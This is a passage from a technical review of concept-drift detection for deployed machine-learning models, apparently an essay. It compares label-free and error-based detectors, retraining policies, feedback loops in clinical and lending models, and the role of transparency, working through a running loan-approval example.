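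D3, a detector by Gözüaçık and colleagues, trains a second classifier to tell old records from new ones. If this classifier does better than chance on records it wasn't trained on, the two samples must differ. With equal numbers of old and new applications, the best strategy for the lender's covariate shift is to guess "old" for type A and "new" for type B, which is right 65% of the time. For the concept drift, no strategy is right more than 50% of the time.

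*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model, the "student", to imitate the predictions of the model in use, the "teacher", and raises an alarm if the imitation gets worse. This can happen when new inputs differ from those the student was trained on. Both models' predictions depend only on the inputs, so a change in P(Y|X) can affect their agreement only if the inputs change too. Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that a change in P(Y|X) may disturb the agreement, but they accept that without outcomes they can monitor only P(X). The method can also miss covariate shift. If a student copied the lender's simple rule perfectly, the two models would agree whatever the mix of applicants.

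Other methods try to ignore harmless changes. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that the same change in the inputs can ruin one classifier and leave another unaffected, depending on where each draws the boundary between its classes. Their method, MD3, tracks the share of inputs close to this boundary, where the classifier is least certain. If the share changes, the operator checks some outcomes. This can reduce false alarms, but an input's distance from a fixed boundary depends only on the input. MD3 therefore cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) that leaves the distribution of inputs the same, although Sethi and Kantardzic describe it as tracking P(Y|X) indirectly.

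*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents CALD, a method for detecting when new cases differ greatly from old ones. It works with a type of model that reads a table of past examples and predicts new cases without separate training for each task. CALD briefly adjusts the last part of the model to keep it correct on some old cases with known outcomes while reversing its predictions on a new batch. If the new batch resembles the old cases, these goals conflict and the error on the old cases stays high. If the new batch is very different, the model can reverse its predictions there without disturbing those on the old cases, so the error is lower. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the error on the old cases is unusually low.

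In tests on 14 datasets, CALD's signal grew with the harm a shift caused and not simply with the size of the shift. That makes it more useful to an operator than a plain distance between samples. However, Nguyen and colleagues' proof for the method covers only extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it. For moderate shifts they rely on measurements. On nine of those ten datasets, the two goals conflicted less on shifted data than on familiar data, as the method requires.

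A monitor that reduces each case to a single score can miss even large changes in P(X). *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) shows that when the score measures how well each new case fits the earlier ones, a massive shift can leave the distribution of scores unchanged. In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026), Hallberg Szabadváry replaced images of handwritten digits with images of letters chosen to have matching scores, and the monitor could not detect the switch. Using several different scores reduces this risk, but it does not help detect drift that leaves P(X) unchanged.

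### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods estimate a model's current accuracy directly. The simplest is to average the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to each prediction being right. The lender's model has 90% confidence in each approval and 70% in each refusal. With equal numbers of both, the estimate is 80%, which matches the model's actual accuracy. The table shows what happens after each change in the first worked example.

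| | At the start | Covariate shift | Concept drift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A applicants expected among 200 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 62.5 |
| Gap from the original mix, in standard errors | 0 | 8.5 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Accuracy estimated from confidence | 80% | 74% | 80% | 76.25% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 74% | 55% | 83.75% |

The estimate is exactly right for the covariate shift, because the model's probabilities are still correct for each type of applicant. It is 25 points too high for the concept drift, and it moves in the wrong direction for the label shift.

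Sanderink tested seven published methods of this kind, including average confidence and disagreement between two models. The tests used a classifier that sorts small images into ten classes, run on 95 batches of 10,000 images with various distortions. All seven methods separated accurate from inaccurate batches almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.998 or 0.999. Their estimates of a batch's accuracy were less reliable. Average confidence was off by about 23 percentage points on average because the classifier was overconfident. A method that uses old outcomes to set a confidence threshold and then counts the new images above it was off by about 6 points.

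Sanderink then kept 10,000 undistorted images fixed and changed the correct answers at random in 95 different ways. All seven methods scored exactly 0.500, while a calculation that used the correct answers scored 1.000. Sanderink acknowledges that this result was certain in advance, because none of the methods received the new answers. The test confirms that the argument applies to methods in current use, but it does not show how often real drift leaves the inputs unchanged.

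### Tests on loans and other data

Solozobov ran a similar test on 1.37 million loans made through the American company Lending Club between 2008 and 2018. He trained the model on the 2008 loans, then used four monitors to compare each later year with 2008. The monitors tracked the applicants' details, the distribution of the model's scores, and two measures of its confidence.

To simulate concept drift, Solozobov reversed the recorded outcomes of 3% of loans in the first year of monitoring, rising to 25% from the fifth year onwards. Every monitor gave exactly the same readings as before. As with the relabelled images, the readings could not have changed, because the monitors did not use the outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), Solozobov's companion study of 590,540 online transactions, found the same pattern for fraud.

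In another comparison, Solozobov added random noise to applicants' incomes and debts, which changed the monitors' readings. Also reversing up to 20% of the outcomes did not change the readings any further. So even when the inputs had changed, an operator could not have told from the readings how much additional harm the concept drift had done.

The monitors also reacted strongly to the unaltered data. All four exceeded their alarm thresholds every year from 2012 onwards, so the combined alarm was already at its maximum and could not respond to further damage. The population of borrowers had changed a great deal since 2008, but an operator could not have told from the permanent alarm whether the model was failing or only the mix of borrowers had changed.

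### When inputs and outcomes change together

Pham and colleagues note that many methods described as concept drift detectors assume that the inputs will change when the concept does, and that nothing guarantees this. Defenders of label-free monitoring can reply that real changes rarely leave the inputs exactly as they were. For example, a slump that stops people repaying loans will probably also affect who applies for them. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) warns, using a model that predicts which customers will leave, that operators can observe drift in the inputs directly but need a measure such as accuracy to detect concept drift.

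Sanderink's stock data offer some support for the reply. The ranking model broke down 39 times, and in 16 of those cases the inputs and scores had drifted more than usual during the previous 20 trading days. An index of this drift predicted poor performance ten trading days ahead with an AUROC of 0.64, while disagreement between two ranking models did no better than chance. Input monitoring therefore gave some warning but missed more than half of the failures. These results come from one small group of stocks, selected with hindsight, and "more than usual" is a crude test, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere.

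An operator can rely on the reply only if the inputs change enough for a monitor to notice and the operator knows what the change implies about outcomes. Suppose the slump cuts type A's repayment rate to 40% and also lowers its share of applicants from 50% to 45%. Among 200 applications, the lender would expect 90 from type A instead of 100, a gap of only 1.4 standard errors. With 2,000 applications, the gap would be about 4.5 standard errors, which is hard to miss. But the lender would see the same gap if the mix of applicants had changed but repayment rates had not. Accuracy would be 79% in that case and 56.5% after the slump.

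An assumption about how inputs relate to outcomes can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose type A's share of applicants falls to 31.25%. If the lender assumes covariate shift, it will keep its old repayment rates for each type and conclude that accuracy is 76.25% and that 10% of approved loans will default. If it assumes label shift, it can use type A's unchanged shares of repayers (75%) and defaulters (12.5%) to calculate the new overall repayment rate. The rate is (0.3125 − 0.125) / (0.75 − 0.125) = 30%, which implies an accuracy of 83.75% and a default rate of 28% among approved loans. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) also uses the label-shift reasoning that if P(X|Y) is fixed, any change in P(X) must come from a change in P(Y). But the lender cannot determine from the applications alone which assumption is true.

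Han and colleagues stress that their impossibility result does not rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or a known limit on how far the joint distribution can move. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that every label-free method needs some assumption of this kind, and its formula shows how far detection can fall without one. Suppose a monitor should flag outliers, meaning inputs foreign to the training data, but may wrongly flag at most 5% of ordinary inputs. If 10% of new inputs are outliers that look like the most unusual 5% of ordinary ones, unusual inputs make up 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14.5% of the total. The same inputs could appear with no outliers if the ordinary inputs had drifted, and the monitor could then flag only 5% of the total. Because it cannot tell the two cases apart, it cannot guarantee to catch more than 5 / 14.5, or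 34%, of the outliers.

A small sample of outcomes can replace such an assumption. Pham and colleagues' detector groups similar recent cases and asks experts to supply the outcomes for no more than about 1% of them. How many outcomes an operator needs depends on the question. Han and colleagues' method requires at least 57 per class to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a classifier's lists include the right answer at least 90% of the time in each of ten classes. The lender could answer a simpler question with fewer. Among 20 recent type A borrowers with known outcomes, it would expect 18 to have repaid if only the mix of applicants had changed, and eight if the slump had cut their repayment rate to 40%.

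## What detectors can tell once outcomes arrive

Once outcomes arrive, an operator can count a model's errors and see whether they have become more common. Most drift detectors automate this count, and they differ mainly in how they distinguish a real increase from chance variation. An alarm indicates that the model is wrong more often than before. The cause may be something other than a change in P(Y|X), and P(Y|X) can change a great deal without setting off an alarm.

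### The Drift Detection Method

Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). It treats every prediction as a trial that comes out right or wrong. After n cases, p is the share of errors so far, and its standard deviation is

s = √(p(1 − p) / n)

DDM stores the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest and calls them p_min and s_min. It then checks two levels after each new case:

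- a warning, if p + s reaches p_min + 2 s_min;
- an alarm, if p + s reaches p_min + 3 s_min.

The program saves incoming cases from the warning onwards. If the alarm follows, it trains a new model on only those cases. If the error rate drops back first, it treats the warning as false.

Suppose that the lender's model has been wrong in 20% of 1,000 cases when the slump raises its error rate to 45%, and that every outcome is known immediately. Then s_min is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) = 0.0126, so the warning level is 0.225 and the alarm level is 0.238. After 54 further cases, the lender would expect about 224 errors in 1,054 cases. That makes p 0.213 and p + s just over 0.225, which triggers the warning. The alarm comes after about 113 further cases. The lender would then have about 60 cases since the warning to train a new model on, about 30 of them from type A. These are enough to show that most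 type A applicants now default, but far too few to train a model with dozens of inputs.

At 1,000 applications a month, 113 cases arrive in less than four days. But if the lender waits 12 months for each outcome, the alarm comes a year late. In practice, the lender can count errors only among approved loans. Among those, the slump raises the error rate from 10% to 60%, and after 500 ordinary loans, DDM would need only about 28 loans from the slump to raise the alarm. Waiting for outcomes therefore delays the alarm far more than the statistical test does.

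DDM also takes longer to detect a change as its history grows, because it averages new errors with all the earlier results. After 10,000 stable cases instead of 1,000, the same drop in accuracy would take about 330 cases to trigger the alarm.

Gama and colleagues tried the method on electricity prices from New South Wales. A decision tree trained on all past data mispredicted 18.7% of price movements on the final day. When DDM determined how much past data to train on, the error was 10.4%, equal to the best result from an exhaustive search over starting dates. DDM also raised no alarm on census data collected at a single time, where there should have been no drift. It helped much less on an artificial dataset with gradual drift, where a neural network's error fell only from 23.3% to 22.5%.

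### Adaptive windows and cumulative sums

Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, deals with the dilution by forgetting. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that nobody has to guess in advance how fast the data will change. ADWIN keeps a window of recent errors and tries many ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a set limit, it drops the older part and signals a change. In one form, the limit is

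√(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of cases in the two parts, n is their sum, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With δ at 0.002, the lender's slump would trigger ADWIN after about 133 cases if the window held 1,000 stable cases, and after about 136 if it held 10,000. ADWIN is therefore slightly slower than DDM when the history is short and much faster when it is long.

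Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) tests, which Page introduced in 1954, add up small excesses over an expected value and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The lender might expect 20% errors and allow five points of slack. Each error then adds 0.75 to a running total, each correct prediction subtracts 0.25, and the total never drops below zero. At the expected 20% error rate, the total tends to fall by 0.05 per case, so it stays near zero. At 45% errors, it rises by an average of 0.20 per case and would pass a threshold of 20 after about 100 cases. The Page–Hinkley test is a variant that compares errors with their running average instead of a fixed target.

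### When errors and drift part

Suppose type A's repayment rate falls from 90% to 70% and type B's from 30% to 10%. The model is now right about only 70% of type A applicants, but it is right about 90% of type B, whom it refuses. Accuracy is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 80%, as before, even though P(Y|X) has changed for every applicant and the default rate on approved loans has tripled from 10% to 30%. No test of the overall error rate can detect this drift, because that rate has not changed, just as no test of the inputs can detect drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

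The lender could detect this by keeping separate counts. If it ran DDM on approved loans alone, the alarm would come after about 77 more loans. But each extra count adds another chance of a false alarm. An operator who watches 20 independent groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, will get at least one false alarm in 64% of months.

Detectors can also raise an alarm when there is no concept drift. The advertising campaign raised the error rate from 20% to 26% without any drift of this kind. DDM would raise an alarm after roughly 890 cases, but retraining would not help. According to *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, the main advantage of error-based detectors is that they react only when performance suffers. This helps an operator decide whether to look into a problem, but it is less useful for deciding what the problem is.

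### False alarms and missed drifts

Researchers can seldom check detectors on real data because they do not know when the drift occurred. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, got round this by creating the drift themselves. They took seven real datasets, shuffled each to remove any existing drift, and introduced one change at a random point. They compared 14 detectors on four kinds of change, with 50 trials for each dataset and kind:

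- filtering, which drops all cases above the median of one input;
- permutation, which puts the inputs in the wrong order, as a faulty data feed might;
- a class prior change, which makes one class rarer;
- a label swap, which gives all cases of one class the label of another and leaves the inputs alone.

The label swap is concept drift in the strict sense. An alarm counted as correct only if it came after the change began and no later than a set number of cases after it ended, from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset. To avoid overstating any detector's performance, the researchers tested it on each dataset with settings tuned on the other six. The table gives some average ranks for abrupt changes, from 1 (best) to 14 (worst).

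| Detector | Label swap | Class prior | Permutation | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 1.1 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| STEPD | 2.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| ADWIN | 7.1 | 4.1 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| DDM | 9.9 | 6.0 | 11.4 | 7.3 |
| ABCD(X) | 13.1 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 12.7 |

The first four detectors track errors, while ABCD(X) examines only the inputs. It detected scrambled inputs best on every dataset but found none of the label swaps, as expected, because swapping labels leaves the inputs unchanged.

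A detector could rank well and still perform poorly. The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of drifts found, and runs from 0 to 1. SEED had the best F1 score for abrupt label swaps, at only 0.37. A detector called GMA found at least 97% of drifts of every kind, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct, so an engineer would have investigated 12 to 20 alarms for each real drift. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) had also criticized existing detectors for raising many false alarms, but thought they missed few drifts. In the newer tests, most of these detectors missed many drifts.

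Precision is low partly because real drift is rare. If a lender checks its model every month for five years, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it should expect three false alarms. If one real drift occurs in those years and the monitor catches it, only one alarm in four is correct.

Gradual drift was harder for most methods to detect than abrupt drift, even though they had twice as long to find it. In gradual drift, the error rate climbs slowly. According to Khan and Sadaoui, EDDM, a variant of DDM, handles slow changes better by measuring the number of cases between errors, but noise misleads it more easily. Gradual drift is not always harder to detect, however. On three artificial data streams, Cerqueira and colleagues found that most detectors scored higher when the drift was gradual.

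These results probably understate how well an operator could detect drift in a frozen model. The classifier in the experiment kept learning from every case, so its errors began to fall soon after each change. The lender's model doesn't learn, so its error rate would stay at 45% until somebody acted. However, the test also made detection easier in one way, because the detectors received every outcome immediately.

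### Is drift detection ill-posed?

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that drift detection is ill-posed. A detector compares two stretches of data, and its result depends on where each stretch begins and ends. If type A's repayment rate falls evenly from 90% to 40% over a year, comparing the two half-years shows a fall from 77.5% to 52.5%, which is half the true change. Comparing the first month with the last shows a fall of 46 points, but it uses only a sixth of the data, so the estimate is much noisier. Without knowing how the drift actually unfolded, an analyst cannot tell which stretches are best to compare.

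Their other objection is that usually nobody can verify an alarm, so researchers tend to judge a detector by whether retraining after each alarm makes the model more accurate. But retraining on fresh data may help even without drift, especially if neighbouring cases resemble each other. In one of their datasets, on forest types, repeating the previous case's correct answer was right 91.4% of the time and beat every trained model. They also cite earlier comparisons in which detectors that raised more alarms did better, up to a point.

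Gower-Winter and colleagues experimented on 11 data streams. They attached DDM, ADWIN and two input-only detectors to two simple kinds of model, Naive Bayes and a single decision tree that learns case by case. They compared these with two random forests without detectors, each combining the votes of many trees. They retrained one forest at fixed intervals on all past data, and the other at fixed intervals on only the latest batch.

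The periodically retrained forests usually beat the simple models with detectors, though the result was closer against more advanced methods. A retrained forest was the most accurate method on three of the 11 streams, and the Adaptive Random Forest, which has built-in drift detectors, was the most accurate on another three. But the adaptive forest could learn after every case, while the retrained forests learned only at each retraining. When the researchers put it on the same schedule, one of the two plain forests was more accurate than it on all 11 streams.

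This is good evidence that the type of model can matter more than the detector, but weaker evidence that detectors are useless. The experiment did not include a plain random forest with a separate detector, so it cannot show whether alarms would have improved the strongest models. A fairer test compares alarms with resets at regular intervals on the same model. With single decision trees, all five detectors had a better median rank than regular resets, but with Naive Bayes, regular resets did better than three of the five. Alarms therefore had some value, which depended on the model.

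Other results in the same experiment suggest that detection could help an engineer decide how much past data to keep, if it gives evidence about whether old cases are still valid. On a stream with ten classes, a forest that never retrained was right only 14% of the time, compared with 81% for one that retrained on all past data. Some of that gap arose because the first forest had learned from just 100 cases, but a model clearly had to adapt. The best amount of past data to keep varied from stream to stream. Keeping everything raised accuracy from 63% to 79% on one stream and lowered it from 70% to 63% on another, which recorded insects under abruptly changing conditions.

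The theoretical objection is strongest against the general question "Is there drift?" A lender can ask a narrower question, such as whether more than 15% of the loans approved in March have defaulted. The lender still has to choose the dates and the limit, but the question has a definite answer that it will eventually know. Gower-Winter and colleagues say detection still has a use, but they want it to identify where and how the data changed, not only whether it did.

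### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Retraining is the usual response to drift, and it often works. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), the best type of model averaged 84% accuracy without retraining, while even the worst reached 93% with regular retraining.

More frequent retraining does not always bring further gains. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed six years of emergency visits, from 2018 to 2023. The model's AUROC averaged 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months, and 0.892 with retraining every three months. Even without retraining, the model's ranking of patients did not deteriorate much, but its forecast of beds needed each day, which had been almost exact on the training data, was off by more than seven on average.

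Operators use drift detectors to trigger retraining in the hope of retraining less often without losing accuracy. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two approaches in 3,933 simulated runs. Each run allowed a limited number of retrainings, and the old model stayed in use while its replacement was being prepared. The table gives average accuracy on artificial data after the drift, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

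| When the model retrained | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| At fixed intervals | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent errors passed a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN raised an alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule was the most accurate by 9 to 16 points under abrupt and gradual drift. Under recurring drift the threshold was more accurate, but the difference could have been chance. On real loans from Lending Club, the schedule was again the most accurate and its results varied least.

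The threshold failed because of false alarms. The normal error rate was about 24%, and the model retrained whenever errors in the last 200 cases exceeded 27%. Chance alone moves the error rate in 200 cases by about three points, so roughly one set of 200 in seven would cross the threshold without any drift. With quick deployment, the system used up all its retrainings before the drift began. Slow deployment raised the threshold method's accuracy under abrupt drift from 49% to 72%, about the same as the schedule's, because the system could not start another retraining while one was under way. A simple limit on how often alarms can trigger retraining might therefore have removed most of the schedule's advantage.

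ADWIN had the opposite problem on the artificial data, where it rarely raised an alarm under gradual drift. But on records of card payments, of which only 3.5% were fraudulent, it used its whole allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings. The same records illustrate why a change in inputs is a poor reason to retrain. Nearly half of the 428 inputs shifted significantly between the first and second halves, but the model did not become consistently worse.

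Models that also learned a little from every new case hardly benefited from either approach. Dasari found no practically important difference between any retraining policy and no retraining. But these were simple linear models, and they received each outcome immediately. A lender that waits a year for repayments could not update its model this way.

Alarms did better in a trial at the Dutch bank ING. Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Prepared for the Unknown*, studied models that forecast the processor and memory use of the bank's servers two weeks ahead. In most cases, models retrained after an alarm were about as accurate as models retrained on the bank's monthly schedule, but the schedule was better where the data changed quickly. The detector monitored the servers' recorded use, not the models' errors. That record is the outcome the models forecast, so the detector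 had more information than a monitor of loan applications would.

Besides preparing each retrained model, ING has to validate it before using it, which takes considerable work in a large organisation. Validation protects against a bad replacement, and a fully automatic system would skip this step.

### Thresholds, human decisions and withdrawal

An operator can sometimes repair a model without retraining it. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* distinguishes recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks, from revising the model or extending it with new inputs. Recalibration may require estimating only one or two numbers, so a hospital can do it with few recent outcomes. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports that no updating method was best in every earlier comparison, and that the choice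 depended on the number of new cases and how common the outcome was.

Changing the threshold is even quicker, and it was enough when updated mammography equipment made an AI system flag three times as many women. But it works only if the model still ranks cases in the right order. Suppose type A's repayment rate falls to 40% while type B's rises to 80%. The model still gives type A the higher score, so the lender can use it to approve everybody, nobody or type A alone. Approving everybody is the best of these options and is correct 60% of the time. A retrained model would approve only type B and be correct 70% of the time.

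Until a new model is ready, the lender could pass the affected cases to its loan officers, who can ask about things the form leaves out, such as whether an applicant's employer is cutting jobs. But they would have to handle about 500 type A applications a month, and their decisions might be no better than the model's. The lender would need to compare the two on the same kind of case before assuming that people are the safer choice.

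Withdrawing the model makes sense if its replacement would do better. After the slump, refusing everybody would be right more often than the model, so suspending loans is an improvement. After the advertising campaign, accuracy has also fallen, but the model is still the best rule available. Comparing accuracy with its past level would seem to justify withdrawal in both cases. The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in 2020 for a different reason, the burden they placed on nurses, which an error rate does not measure.

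### Retraining on outcomes that the model has changed

Automatic retraining makes sense only if recent outcomes are a better guide than old ones. If a faulty data feed caused the alarm, a retrained model will learn the fault and may be wrong again once engineers repair the feed. The recorded outcomes can also be false. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), a system retrained on a growing dataset labeled partly by people and partly by the previous version of the model. Its accuracy improved, but its bias also increased, meaning that it amplified imbalances in the original data. A lender that recorded every refused applicant as a default would have a similar problem, because its records would make refusing type B applicants look right even if they had become likely to repay.

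Outcomes can also be recorded accurately and still mislead, as when a sepsis alarm prompts treatment that prevents the illness. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes such a model as a victim of its own success. Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients it flags would develop dangerously low blood pressure, and that early treatment prevents this in 40 of them. The records then show only 20 correct warnings out of 100. A detector that counts errors would raise an alarm, although the model is as accurate as before. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that retraining in response could remove the signals that made the model useful.

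Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, explain the error formally. The first model estimates the chance of the outcome given the inputs, E[Y|X]. Once doctors see its score, ρ₀(X), and act on it, a second model trained on the new records estimates something else:

E[Y | X, do(ρ₀(X))]

The last term means "when somebody calculates the old score and shows it to the doctors". If the hospital replaces the old score with the new one, the care the old score prompted disappears, and the new predictions no longer apply. Liley and colleagues compare this to a vaccination campaign that makes flu so rare that vaccination seems unnecessary.

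With repeated retraining, predictions can settle or keep swinging, as they did for the bank's interest rates and the traffic forecasts. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk without extra care, and doctors give more care to patients with higher risk scores, so that the actual risk is 0.4 × (1 − score). The first model predicts 40%, and the extra care lowers the actual risk to 24%. The next model therefore predicts 24%, doctors give less extra care, and the risk rises to 30.4%. With further retraining, the predictions settle at about 28.6%. This is a correct forecast for patients who receive the care that such a score prompts, but it doesn't show that their risk would be 40% without that care.

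If doctors react more sharply, the predictions never settle. Suppose they treat everyone with a score above 20%, and treatment cuts a group's risk from 40% to 10%. The first model predicts 40%, so doctors treat everyone in the group. The second model learns from the results and predicts 10%, so they treat nobody. The third predicts 40% again, and the cycle continues, with the whole group left untreated under every second model. Liley and colleagues assume that each model learns only from the latest period. Keeping older records would soften the swings but not remove the bias.

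*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommendation system that starts with accurate estimates of what users like and is retrained on their clicks. Each recommendation raises the chance of a click by 20%, and withholding one lowers it by as much. After about 10,000 steps of retraining, the estimates are off by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, too high for one group of users and too low for the other.

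Scotland's health service uses a score called SPARRA to predict emergency hospital admissions. When researchers built its fourth version, general practitioners could already see the third and might have acted on it, as *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* points out. The records used to train the new version could therefore be missing admissions that the old one had helped to prevent.

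Liley and colleagues describe three kinds of remedy. Developers can model the interventions explicitly, which requires records of who received what care. They can control the interventions, so that their effect is known. Or they can keep a hold-out group, for whom nobody calculates a score, and retrain on that group's outcomes. A hold-out group gives the cleanest estimate, but its members lose whatever benefit the score would have brought them, and the better the model works, the more they lose. A hospital that keeps the group small to limit this harm will have few cases of rare conditions to learn from.

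## The argument that drift makes transparency more important

If the joint distribution P(X,Y) never changed, a lender could buy a model, check its test score and use it for years without knowing anything else about it. Because of drift, a good score is not enough. This is the basis of an argument for transparency, meaning access to information about a system, such as its training data, its versions, its records of use and the reasons for its outputs. The argument has five premises:

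1. Testing before release shows how well a model works only under conditions like those of the test.
2. Operators use models under conditions that differ from those.
3. Some of these differences do not show up in an operator's own data in time to prevent harm.
4. Information about the system lets an operator foresee the resulting failures or find their cause.
5. Operators are able to use that information.

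If all five premises are true, transparency is more important when drift is possible. The premises don't have to hold for every system, only often enough to matter. The first four depend on how models and data behave, but the fifth is about people, so testing it requires experiments with people.

### Tests and new conditions

Models with the same test score can have learned different rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every string in training and in the first test either was correctly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore pass by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets, and all 270 were at least 99% accurate. The researchers then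 tried 1,000 strings with equal numbers of brackets in the wrong order, such as ")(". Some networks rejected nearly all of these strings and others accepted nearly all. The rule a network learned depended partly on its random starting values.

Broader tests would not remove the need for transparency, even though the second set of strings revealed the difference at once. Somebody has to think of a condition before testing it, and a lender cannot collect repayment records from a slump that has not happened. Some results do carry over to untested conditions, as when AI weather models forecast record heat well, but nobody could have learned that from the test score alone. Premise 1 should therefore be corrected slightly to say that a test score carries over as far as someone has grounds to believe that the relevant conditions are the same. An operator cannot judge this without knowing the test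 conditions.

The main doubt about premise 2 is that new conditions are often harmless. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) compared the first 60% of a large set of online payments with four later periods. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 inputs had shifted significantly, but a fraud classifier trained on the early payments did not get significantly worse, and a direct test found no change in P(Y|X).

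Average accuracy can hide serious losses for particular groups. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, took a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital unexpectedly and moved it from a university hospital to one that serves mostly poorer patients. Average accuracy fell by 6.1%, but it fell by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of the new hospital's patients. Conditions differ almost everywhere, but only some differences do harm, and an operator who monitors average accuracy may not find out which ones.

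### Outcomes that arrive too late

Premise 3 rests on two facts about monitoring. Monitoring inputs cannot reveal concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, and the outcomes that would reveal it can take years to arrive. An operator can sometimes overcome these limits by paying to obtain outcomes early or by not intervening in a few cases and observing what happens.

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups in which 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail discussed how they deal with this. Teams in two groups took no action on a small share of their model's predictions to see what would happen without intervention. Teams in two other groups wanted to do the same but could not because of regulation or business risk.

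The premise therefore holds for the lender, whose borrowers take a year or more to default, and for a hospital that cannot ethically withhold treatment. It is weak for ING's forecasts of server load, because the bank learns the true load within two weeks.

### Five kinds of information

Premise 4 is too vague because "information about the system" covers very different things. The table lists five kinds of information and the question about drift that each can help answer.

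| Kind of transparency | Question it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and intended use | Do conditions here differ from those the model learned from? | Whether the difference matters |
| Version history | Did somebody change the model, its settings or its data feed? | Whether the world has changed |
| Logs and outcomes | Has accuracy fallen, since when and for whom? | Why it has fallen |
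| Stated uncertainty | How many errors should we expect if nothing has changed? | Whether anything has changed |
| Explanations | Which inputs does the model rely on? | Whether those inputs still mean the same |

A description of the training data can be useful before the model makes its first prediction. If the lender's supplier discloses that every training loan came from Northtown, the lender has reason to test the model before using it in Southtown. Definitions matter as much as places and dates, because a hospital that defines sepsis differently from the developer should expect different results.

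Version history helps separate changes in the system from changes in the world. When an AI system suddenly flagged three times as many mammograms for further examination, the date of the scanner's software update pointed to the cause. Such cases seem to be common. In six of the seven focus groups, Leest and colleagues found that data faults were the main kind of failure. One team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting in how source data was imported. Another discovered after a few months that a filter had been removing a quarter of its data.

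The necessary records often exist, but nobody connects them to the alarms. One participant said their team tracked versions, but no one automatically compared configuration changes with sudden changes in the data. Only two of the seven groups had teams with a chart of how data flowed from source to model, and one of these teams used it to find a faulty filter quickly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls such records lineage, and points out that a change in the population and a change in the data processing can affect the same inputs. An operator who sees only the inputs may be unable to tell the two apart.

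A model's stated uncertainty is useful mainly when compared with outcomes. The model gives type A applicants a 90% chance of repaying. Like any confidence score, that figure would stay the same after the slump, but it can be compared with actual repayments.

Leest and colleagues' catalogue of what these teams recorded contains no explanations of individual predictions. It includes error counts, data checks, software versions and, in one group, a model card (a short document about a model and its purpose). Six organisations are a small sample, and most participants worked on models that their own organisation ran, so outside operators may have different needs. But the teams described how they had used other kinds of information to diagnose real failures.

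### What an explanation can reveal about drift

An explanation e(f, x) is calculated from the model f and an input x. It does not use the outcome Y, so explanations have the same limit as other label-free monitoring. If the model is fixed, pure concept drift leaves them unchanged.

A common type of explanation uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a prediction among the model's inputs. The values for one applicant add up to the difference between that applicant's prediction and the average prediction. The lender's model predicts that 90% of type A applicants and 30% of type B applicants will repay, and its average prediction is 60%. If type is the only input, its Shapley value is +30 points for every type A applicant and −30 points for every type B applicant.

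After the slump, only 40% of type A applicants repay, and the true average is 35%. Type A applicants are now only 5 points above average, but the explanation still gives +30, which describes the model correctly but not the applicants. Retraining the model on enough new outcomes would change the explanation to +5, but by then the lender would already have learned of the drift from those outcomes.

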